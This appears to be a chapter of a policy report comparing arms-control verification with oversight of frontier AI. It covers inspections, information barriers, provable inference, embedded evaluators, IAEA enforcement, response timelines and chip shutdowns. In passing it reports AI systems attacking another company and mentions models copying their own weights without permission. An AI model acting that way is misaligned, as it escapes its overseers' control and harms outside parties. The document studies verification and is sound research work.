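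Reports to governments are less uniform. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, and its accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The same accident could therefore produce two reports under different definitions, and neither law requires anyone to warn a developer in China. The OECD published a common format for AI incidents in 2025, and the signatories of the Paris Call have promised one for test results.

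The table compares the information that satellite operators share with the main kinds of AI safety data.

| Information | Who else can check it | What a rival or attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite's current orbit | Anyone with a good enough telescope or radar | When the satellite will pass overhead |
| A planned manoeuvre | Nobody beforehand, but anyone with such instruments afterwards | Usually little |
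| An AI incident that harmed outsiders | Victims and investigators, in part | Possibly a method to copy |
| An AI incident inside a company | Only people with access to its records | Knowledge of weak safeguards |
| The result of a safety test | Anyone who can run the same test on the same model | Weaknesses to exploit |
| A warning of a dangerous capability | Developers of similar models | Knowledge of what is possible, and perhaps how to do it |

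Outsiders can check satellite orbits more easily than reports on AI systems, but the difference is partly exaggerated. The information missing before the 2009 satellite collision was Iridium's manoeuvre plan, which no telescope could have revealed in advance. Outsiders can also check some AI results. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models with some safeguards switched off and published their findings, so each could look for problems that its rival had missed or played down. Anyone can repeat such tests on an open-weight model.

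Incidents are much harder to check. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical details needed to confirm the story or look for the same attackers elsewhere. Volunteers and the OECD keep public databases of AI incidents, but they rely largely on press reports. Their work is a little like that of hobbyists with telescopes, except that they cannot see anything that stays inside a company.

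This gives developers a reason not to report incidents. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents a year, and one reports eight while the other reports two. Anyone who counts the reports will conclude that the more honest company is four times as dangerous. A satellite operator gains less by withholding data because others can still see its satellite. Confidential reporting makes honesty less damaging to a company, and California's emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries. But confidential reporting does not reveal the incidents a company leaves out, which somebody would have to find in the company's own records.

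Sharing can also help the wrong people. Until developers fix the flaw, others can use a detailed account of how someone got past a model's safeguards to do the same. Software companies usually tell the affected firms about a flaw first and the public later. The 1986 principles on satellite images similarly gave the photographed country a claim to the pictures. The military limited the details in its warnings to Iridium by reporting the objects that threatened the company's satellites and withholding the rest of its catalogue. In May 2025 Anthropic gave a comparable warning about AI. It announced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or similar weapon, but it did not publish the dangerous answers.

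This solution covers fewer cases between rival governments. The owner of a secret satellite can still steer it away from everyone else's, which is why other operators can tolerate the secrecy. A government that conceals a new way to make models better at cyberattacks gives others no such protection, and a useful warning might reveal the method. The government would probably keep such a finding for its own armed forces. Rivals have more reason to share warnings about dangers that neither wants, such as a model that copies its weights to outside computers without permission. A short message describing the behaviour and the conditions that produced it could help another developer look for the same problem without revealing how to build a stronger model. A US-Chinese channel for AI incidents could start with messages like these, provided each side knew whom to contact.

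## Letting inspectors in while keeping secrets

A government can leave whatever it wants to protect out of a warning, but it has less control when it admits inspectors, because people who come to look for one thing may see a great deal else. Negotiators have tried to limit this with rules that let the host conceal secrets irrelevant to the inspection, and with instruments that reveal only the answer to one question.

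### What a host may cover

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, whether or not the host has declared it, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop one of these challenge inspections only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

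In exchange, the host gets managed access, which lets it shield secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The treaty text in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lists the host's options. The host may clear papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off its computers. It may ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

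The host must then make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it covered has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. If it gives less than full access, it must offer some other way to settle the concern. It may take measures to protect national security, but may not use that right to hide a violation.

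The host can also insist that sample analysis show only whether chemicals on the convention's three lists, or their breakdown products, are present. This protects a company's recipes, but it limits inspectors to lists that can be out of date. Until members added the Novichok nerve agents in 2019, a host could have insisted on an analysis that excluded them. If samples leave the site, at least two approved laboratories analyse them, and the host may keep duplicates to check the results.

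Similar rules cover the inspectors' report. The host sees a draft within 20 days and can mark information that it does not want to leave the OPCW's secretariat. The secretariat decides whether to accept the host's changes, and is meant to do so "wherever possible". It keeps the detailed evidence in its files and sends member states a general account, which must also assess how much access the host allowed. The convention's annex on confidentiality is as binding as the convention itself, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Under that annex, which is part of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, officials who leak secrets face discipline and in serious cases can lose their immunity from prosecution.

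The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands, and at an undeclared site it can then delay entry for up to 108 hours, so it can have five days' warning. Meanwhile it must record every vehicle that leaves, and once inspectors reach the perimeter they can watch the exits and sample the air, soil and waste water outside. Chemical residues are hard to remove in five days, but an operator could send model weights out by cable at 10 gigabits a second, or about 13 minutes per terabyte, and nobody watching the gates would notice. Managed access to a data centre would therefore work best for counting chips, or for checking records that the operator could no longer alter.

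### A right that nobody has used

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considered one after a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, killing about 43 people. He called it "uncharted territory".

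Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may be reluctant to request a challenge inspection because they have to submit their evidence, which could expose an intelligence source. The accused country might also retaliate with a request of its own. Members have less confrontational options, such as asking for clarification through the OPCW, and in Syria the organisation sent fact-finding missions with the government's consent. Optimists add that the threat of an inspection may be enough to deter violations, although nobody can test this.

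A government that accuses a rival of cheating also risks an inspection that finds nothing. Suppose the government is 70% sure that the rival is cheating, and inspectors would find a real violation 60% of the time. They would then have only a 42% chance of finding one. If they find nothing, there is still a 48% chance that the rival is cheating, but the rival will claim that the inspectors have cleared it. A government that thinks this way will prefer to keep its suspicions and evidence to itself.

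### Proving that an object is a warhead

Inspectors under New START counted shapes beneath a cover and accepted each as a warhead. This was safe because each one counted against the host's limit, so the host had no reason to pass off dummies as weapons. Under a treaty that required states to dismantle warheads, the host would have a reason to hand over dummies and hide the real weapons, so inspectors would have to confirm that each object was genuine.

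A detailed measurement of an object's radiation would largely settle this, but it could also reveal how much plutonium the weapon contains and how its parts are arranged. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers from helping other states make nuclear weapons, which is a further reason to keep the measurement from international inspectors.

Engineers have tried to solve the problem with an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement but shows inspectors only the conclusion. It works in four steps:

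1. The host places the object, in a closed container, next to the device.
2. Sensors record gamma rays, whose energies identify the plutonium isotopes, and neutrons, which indicate the mass.
3. A sealed processor with no outside connection compares the results with limits that both sides have agreed.
4. A green or red light gives the answer, and the device erases the measurements.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed this approach between 1996 and 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, a project to let the agency check plutonium from dismantled weapons. The measuring device had to check whether the container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was low enough for weapons, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed minimum. The technical work largely succeeded, and a Russian weapons laboratory demonstrated a working device to American specialists in 2009.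 But neither government ever submitted material in classified form for inspection.

The two sides have to fix the limits in advance, because repeated yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret value. If inspectors could change the minimum mass after each answer, they could halve the range of possible values every time. Ten answers would narrow a mass between zero and 8 kg to within 8 grams.

Both sides must also trust the device, but each has grounds to reject one that the other built. The host fears that a hidden memory or transmitter would leak its secrets, while the inspectors fear that a hidden switch would turn the light green for a dummy.

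Britain and Norway faced this problem in joint trials that began in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, the Norwegians played a nuclear-armed country dismantling a weapon, the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons, and radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The partners designed an information barrier together so that each could examine every part. They also concluded that a real host would not let inspectors take away equipment that had measured a weapon, because the equipment might still hold secret data.

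Random selection gets round part of this difficulty. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices, and the inspectors choose one to use and take the other nine home, unused, to dismantle. If the host has tampered with one device, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors use it and a 90% chance that they find it. If the host has tampered with more than one, at least one will be among those they dismantle. But this assumes that the inspectors can recognise tampering, which is hard in modern electronics. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described an information barrier built around the 6502, a processor introduced in 1975, whose designers would not have planned to deceive warhead inspectors. It has only a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100 AI chip.

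### A test that never records the secret

An information barrier still measures the secret before hiding it. In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the inspectors' detectors never contain the secret. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The host fires neutrons through the warhead at a bank of detectors on the far side. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. But the host has secretly preloaded each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. The table uses invented numbers and a target of 1,000.

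| Detector position | Secret starting count | Added by a real warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a dense part | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Behind a light part | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 750 | 950 |

With a real warhead, inspectors see a count of 1,000 in every detector, give or take about 32 from random variation, and learn nothing about the design. A count of 950 could be due to chance, but 1,200 almost certainly could not. The proposed detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so they contain no electronics for either side to tamper with.

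A dishonest host could choose starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which to use on a reference warhead and which on the object they are testing. A set made for the fake has a 50% chance of being placed behind the reference warhead, where its totals would be wrong. After ten rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is about one in 1,000.

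The reference warhead must be genuine. Inspectors could pick it at random from missiles on duty, since a country that armed those missiles with dummies would have no deterrent. Princeton researchers tested the method in 2016 on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes, and the detectors distinguished different patterns without recording any of them. For use in a treaty, the method would have to do the same with real weapons.

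### The protocol that failed

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add the inspections that the 1972 treaty lacked. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some other plants, accept short visits to randomly chosen sites, and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft that July, and the talks collapsed.

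Wasil and colleagues attribute the refusal to concerns about proprietary information. A drug company's most valuable secret may be the strain of microbe that makes its product, and a visitor who left with a living sample could grow more. American officials also worried about protecting their biodefence work. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret projects, including a small germ factory that government scientists had built from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same.

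They also doubted that the protocol would catch anyone. The same tanks can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and an operator can sterilise them quickly. An inspection that found nothing might therefore reassure other countries without good reason.

Supporters replied that the host would have controlled access during the random visits, and that chemical companies already underwent inspections. Britain had run practice inspections at pharmaceutical plants in the 1990s and reported that inspectors could do their work without learning trade secrets. Supporters expected the protocol to make cheating riskier and more awkward, but never claimed it would detect every case. They also complained that American negotiators had helped weaken the draft before the United States criticized it as too weak.

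The defenders answered the concern about trade secrets well but were less convincing on detection. A host with enough discretion to protect a valuable strain could often use that discretion to hide a weapon. Chemical inspectors can avoid this problem by testing a sample only for listed chemicals. The biological negotiators had no equally decisive test, since a legitimate laboratory may keep the same dangerous microbes as a weapons programme.

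### The secrets in a data centre

AI inspectors could come across four kinds of secret: model weights, training methods, customers' data, and military or intelligence work. Weights are more like a living microbe than a warhead design, because someone who copies them needs only chips to use them, while someone who learns a warhead design still has to obtain plutonium and build the bomb. Training methods are even easier to take away, because an inspector might remember a useful one after a single conversation.

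Baker thinks nuclear experience shows that such fears are manageable if engineers develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. Nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even exchanged the locations of nuclear bases. This is good evidence that governments can tolerate inspectors near their secrets, though it is weaker evidence for secrets small enough to fit on a portable drive.

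Daley suggests that chips could use cryptography to certify their own work without disclosing the training process. Cryptographers can already do something similar for a model's replies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method in which a provider commits to a model using a code that is calculated from the weights but does not reveal them. The provider can then attach to each reply a proof that this model produced it. The company suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

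The prototype, FlashProve, works on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. One H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens, or fragments of text, a second, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving a reply uses 72 to 94 times as much computing as producing it.

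No company would prove which model wrote every reply, because that would take too much computing, but inspectors could ask for proofs of a sample. If a provider had used the wrong model for 1% of its replies, proofs for 300 randomly chosen replies would have a 95% chance of exposing it. One H100 could produce the proofs in about 47 minutes. The provider would have to record all its replies before learning which ones the inspectors had chosen.

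This has a great advantage over an information barrier because inspectors can check the proof on their own computer with software they have examined. The host still has to trust the program that makes the proofs, since a mistake there might leak something about the weights. Anthropic's team used a proof assistant to establish that the protocol is sound and keeps the weights secret, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the running code matches the protocol exactly. Programmers have to check by hand the part of the code that generates the proofs.

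Proofs about training are much further behind. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove that one training step had been done correctly for an image model with 10 million weights. Llama 4 Maverick has 40,000 times as many weights, and training a large model takes many thousands of steps. For now, a more practical check is to repeat random segments of a run on trusted chips, but those chips have to hold the weights and data during the check.

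### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest thing to AI inspection in practice began in the autumn of 2026, when American companies let outside evaluators work in their offices. Until then, evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

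In September Dario Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access" at Anthropic, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Both companies also cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks.

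OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models work against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review OpenAI's own safety tests. METR plans to search for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likens Goodfire's role to contract work.

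The table compares the terms of three of these arrangements, as the evaluators and companies have described them.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication | What it may say about those limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
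| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions, and which questions it could not assess |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only inside the company | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

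Anthropic has improved its terms for outside reviewers. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a company document under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic removed nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has now given up that right.

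The first major report under the new terms shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they cannot weigh it themselves.

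OpenAI's terms are stricter. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no evaluator could see the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not "employee-like", but its full findings, including those it cannot publish, will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

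### Access as a favour and access as a right

A company that grants access can also reduce it. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed its safety pilot with Apollo, which might leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also points to social ties between METR's staff and AI companies. Amodei had compared resident evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law, and a bank cannot remove them.

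The two kinds of access also differ in who decides what stays secret. A state under challenge inspection can propose cuts to the report, but the OPCW's secretariat decides whether to make them. Anthropic makes that decision itself. A state that hides something from inspectors must offer them another way to resolve their doubts, while Transluce can only ask for more access and report that OpenAI refused.

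Resident evaluators do have the advantage of more time. A challenge inspection ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it, while Apollo's team has four months and can study how models behaved during training. Treaty negotiators could learn from their experience which records matter and which secrets companies most want to keep. But evaluators chosen and approved by an American company would do little to reassure the Chinese government, especially if that company had also edited their report.

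A treaty right to inspect can fail too. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. But a president who refused an inspection would be breaking a promise to more than 190 other governments, and the refusal would arouse suspicion. By contrast, when OpenAI kept its evaluators out of Slack, critics could accuse it only of falling short of its chief executive's promise.

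## Judging a violation and responding in time

When a government refuses inspectors, or inspectors find something wrong, other governments have to decide whether that government has broken the agreement and how to respond. The IAEA has a long-established procedure for this, and its dispute with Iran shows how slow and inconclusive the procedure can be.

### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

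Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board agrees that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the case to all member states, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains that the statute uses the word "shall" for each step, so in theory the process is automatic. In practice, the Board controls the timing. It can make its finding and send its reports on the same day or, as in Iran's latest case, leave almost 15 months between them.

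The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members, each with one vote and no veto. It can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority, although the budget needs a two-thirds majority.

The leading nuclear states get seats on the Board without being elected. Each year the outgoing Board gives seats to the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions has none of those ten, the Board also gives a seat to that region's most advanced member. Wasil and colleagues note that in practice this fills 13 seats. All the agency's members elect the other 22 for two-year terms, under quotas for each region. Producing uranium counts towards being advanced, which helped South Africa hold Africa's reserved seat until the Board gave it to Egypt in 1977.

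The Board can cut off the agency's technical help. Suspending a member's privileges takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all the agency's members. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country, or authorise force. For that it needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. By 2022 the Board had found six states in non-compliance (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), none of which had a veto. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an AI agreement, both have one. If an AI agency relied on the Security Council, it could report a violation by either country, but that country could veto any punishment.

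### Iran

An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear sites in August 2002. Inspectors confirmed much of the story, and the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the exposure. Further sanctions and long negotiations led to the 2015 deal, which limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67% and allowed extensive inspection. The United States withdrew in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually abandoned the limits.

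On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, for failing to explain undeclared material and activities. Saudi Gazette reports that 19 of the 35 members voted in favour. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. An attack on that scale takes more than a day to prepare, so the vote can't have been its main cause.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. But inspectors lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, and by December 2026 nobody had checked it for almost 18 months. Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment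 plant at Isfahan. They were due to visit it on the day the strikes began, and the agency does not know exactly where it is, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Inspectors lost access in stages. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) said its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites in Iran. They stopped all field work in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again, and resumed it in June only at the Bushehr power station. FDD (2026), an American think tank that favours pressure on Iran, says Iran allows those visits because Russia insists on them.

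The Board called on Iran in June to declare its remaining enriched uranium. On 9 September it referred the case to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against. In *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026), the analyst Ali Vaez calls the referral "an exercise in futility", since either country can veto new sanctions.

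Iran says that it will resume full cooperation when conditions permit, but that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect. Iran also fears leaks, because the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, answers that access is a legal obligation. He is right about the law, but Iran has the same fear that Coe and Vaynman found in Saddam Hussein's Iraq, since inspectors who located Iran's uranium would also have located the next target for an attack.

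### Syria and the missile treaties

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 ships had taken the last of them abroad for destruction. Chemical attacks continued, and in April 2020 an OPCW team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. In April 2021, four years after those attacks, the organisation's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. Wasil notes that Russia's support for Syria blocked anything stricter in the Security Council.

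The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over a single missile. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 km, which the treaty banned. Russia eventually acknowledged the missile, the 9M729, but said it could not fly 500 km and accused the United States of violations too. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and the United States kept most of its evidence secret. The treaty had a joint commission for such disputes, but it could not decide anything unless both sides agreed. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. It said Russia had by then deployed several battalions of the missile.

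New START's problems were visible without anyone having to find a hidden weapon. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was refusing to reschedule inspections and had not met with the treaty's joint commission since October 2021, the first formal American accusation in the treaty's 12 years. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine, and in June the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The treaty expired in February 2026. Joint commissions can work when both governments want them to. The one under START I, for example, settled several disputes.

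### Failing to detect and failing to act

Wasil and colleagues studied the IAEA, the START treaties, the two conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among exporters of arms and dual-use goods. They drew five main lessons:

- agreements need strong verification;
- governing bodies usually give extra power to technically advanced countries while reserving seats for each region;
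- negotiators have to balance openness against commercial and state secrets;
- agreements have to adapt as technology changes, which requires expert staff;
- benefits, such as help with peaceful nuclear energy, encourage states to join.

The paper also discusses enforcement, but leaves it out of the lessons in its summary. Its cases suggest that enforcement belongs near the top of that list. Only the Soviet biological programme was clearly a failure of detection. Everyone could see Russia refusing inspections under New START, and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could see it blocking updates to their list of controlled goods. They could not expel Russia because they decide everything by consensus and have no procedure for expulsion.

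The table separates the two kinds of failure.

| Case | How others found out | What they did | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Defectors, from 1989 | Little until then | Detection |
| Iran's secret sites before 2002 | An opposition group, then inspectors | Sanctions and the 2015 deal, which the United States left | Detection, then keeping the deal |
| Syria after 2013 | International investigators | Suspended some of its rights | Action |
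| INF Treaty | American intelligence | Argued for five years, then the United States left | Agreeing on the facts |
| New START | Russia openly refused inspections | Protested and retaliated | Action |
| Iran since June 2025 | Inspectors lost access | Referred it to the Security Council | Both |

Better sensors would have helped most in the first two cases and perhaps in the INF dispute, if both sides had accepted the readings. They would not have helped with New START. The two failures are connected, though, because doubt about evidence gives an ally of the accused country a respectable reason to block a response. Russia, for example, disputed the OPCW's findings on Syria. An AI agency would therefore need evidence that third countries could check, even where Washington and Beijing had already made up their minds.

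### How much time there is to respond

Even a correct decision is useless if it comes too late. The warning time that an agreement provides is:

Warning time = A − (C + D + R)

A is the time from the first detectable sign of a violation until the violator's advantage becomes irreversible. C, D and R are the times others need to confirm the violation, decide on a response and carry it out. If C, D and R add up to more than A, the response comes too late, even though the inspectors did their job. The IAEA's timeliness goals cover only how soon inspectors should notice a diversion, not D or R.

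For AI, the critical point may be the end of a training run, because the developer can then copy the model. Suppose a secret run takes 100 days and inspectors notice signs of it on day 20, 80 days before it ends. On the OPCW's timetable, a challenge inspection could take more than eight days from notice to departure, and the draft report another 20, so confirmation takes about a month. If the case just misses a quarterly board meeting, the decision takes another 90 days. With one day to shut down the chips, the warning time is 80 − (30 + 90 + 1) = −41 days, meaning the shutdown comes 41 days after the run ends. If the board could meet within five days, the warning time would be 44 days. The IAEA's statute lets its Board meet whenever it chooses, so an AI agreement could copy that rule and add a deadline.

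Larger data centres leave much less time. Colossus 2 in Memphis could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days and one of 10^27 FLOP in about 19 days. No committee could confirm the shorter run and stop it before it finished. For such sites, an agreement would have to rely on advance declarations, monitors already in place and a response that needed no new vote.

### What a year of argument would cost

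AI also keeps improving while governments argue. METR tracks this with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes on half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 12-month dispute would span about 3.3 doublings, a roughly tenfold increase. Public models could already manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so a tenfold increase would bring that to 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

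The result depends heavily on the pace. The table compares the November estimate with the slower long-run trend METR found in 2025, a doubling time of seven months.

| Length of dispute | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 6 times |

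Eighteen months is about how long Iran's uranium has gone unchecked. Either column is a good argument for settling AI disputes in weeks.

A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A tenfold increase in the horizon does not make AI ten times as useful or as dangerous. METR (2026), one of the measure's creators, explains that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work AI can take over. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

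METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling times by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time were off by 10%, the horizons would grow by a factor of about eight to 13 in a year.

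A more basic criticism is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and found the projected horizons 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. The tenfold growth would still hold if the gap stayed constant, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than projected between June and October. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. If that continues, projections that assume a constant doubling time will underestimate progress.

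For a treaty, the important thing is how far a violator gets ahead of everyone else. The tenfold growth gives it no particular advantage if all sides keep developing AI during a dispute. But if the others have stopped, the violator could gain roughly a tenfold lead, provided it has as many chips and as much talent as the companies behind the trend. A treaty that bans development therefore needs a much faster procedure for handling violations than one that only requires countries to declare it.

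### Switching off chips and power

Supporters of an AI agreement have a good reply to some of this, which is that operators can shut off chips and power far faster than a state can dismantle a weapons programme. The United States and the Soviet Union needed three years to destroy the 2,692 missiles covered by the INF Treaty, and removing Syria's declared chemicals took about nine months. Operators can stop a training run in minutes, which makes R in the formula almost zero.

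But somebody has to give the order.

| Response | Who could order it | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run | The host government, if its law allows | Minutes to hours | The accused government decides, and the developer can resume from a saved copy |
| Cut off electricity | The host government or the grid operator | Minutes | Some sites have their own turbines |
| Stop selling chips | Governments of supplier countries | Days to order, months or years to take effect | Installed chips keep working |
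| Refuse to renew chip licences | Whoever issues the licences | When the current licence runs out | A rival could abuse the power |
| Resume work that the agreement restricts | Any other member | Immediately | This may end the agreement |

The fastest measures rely on the government under suspicion, so they would work well against a company that had broken the rules without its government's knowledge, but badly against a secret state project.

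Foreign governments can cut chip supplies without the host's consent. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could together deprive most countries of advanced chips and the machines that make them. A cutoff would limit the next, larger training run but would hardly affect one already under way, because a developer with 29,000 H100s needs no more chips to finish in 100 days. China could not cut off the United States in the same way, although it could restrict the rare earths that electronics manufacturers need.

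Hardware could close some of this gap. Wasil and colleagues mention proposals for chips that would alert an international authority if they detected unauthorised code or network patterns. Chips could go further and stop working unless they regularly received a new licence. An authority could then halt a run without entering the building, unless the owner had disabled the mechanism. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down a country's AI laboratories, hospitals, banks and armed forces, and neither the United States nor China is likely to give anyone that power over ordinary computing. They might accept it for a few declared sites that only train very large models.

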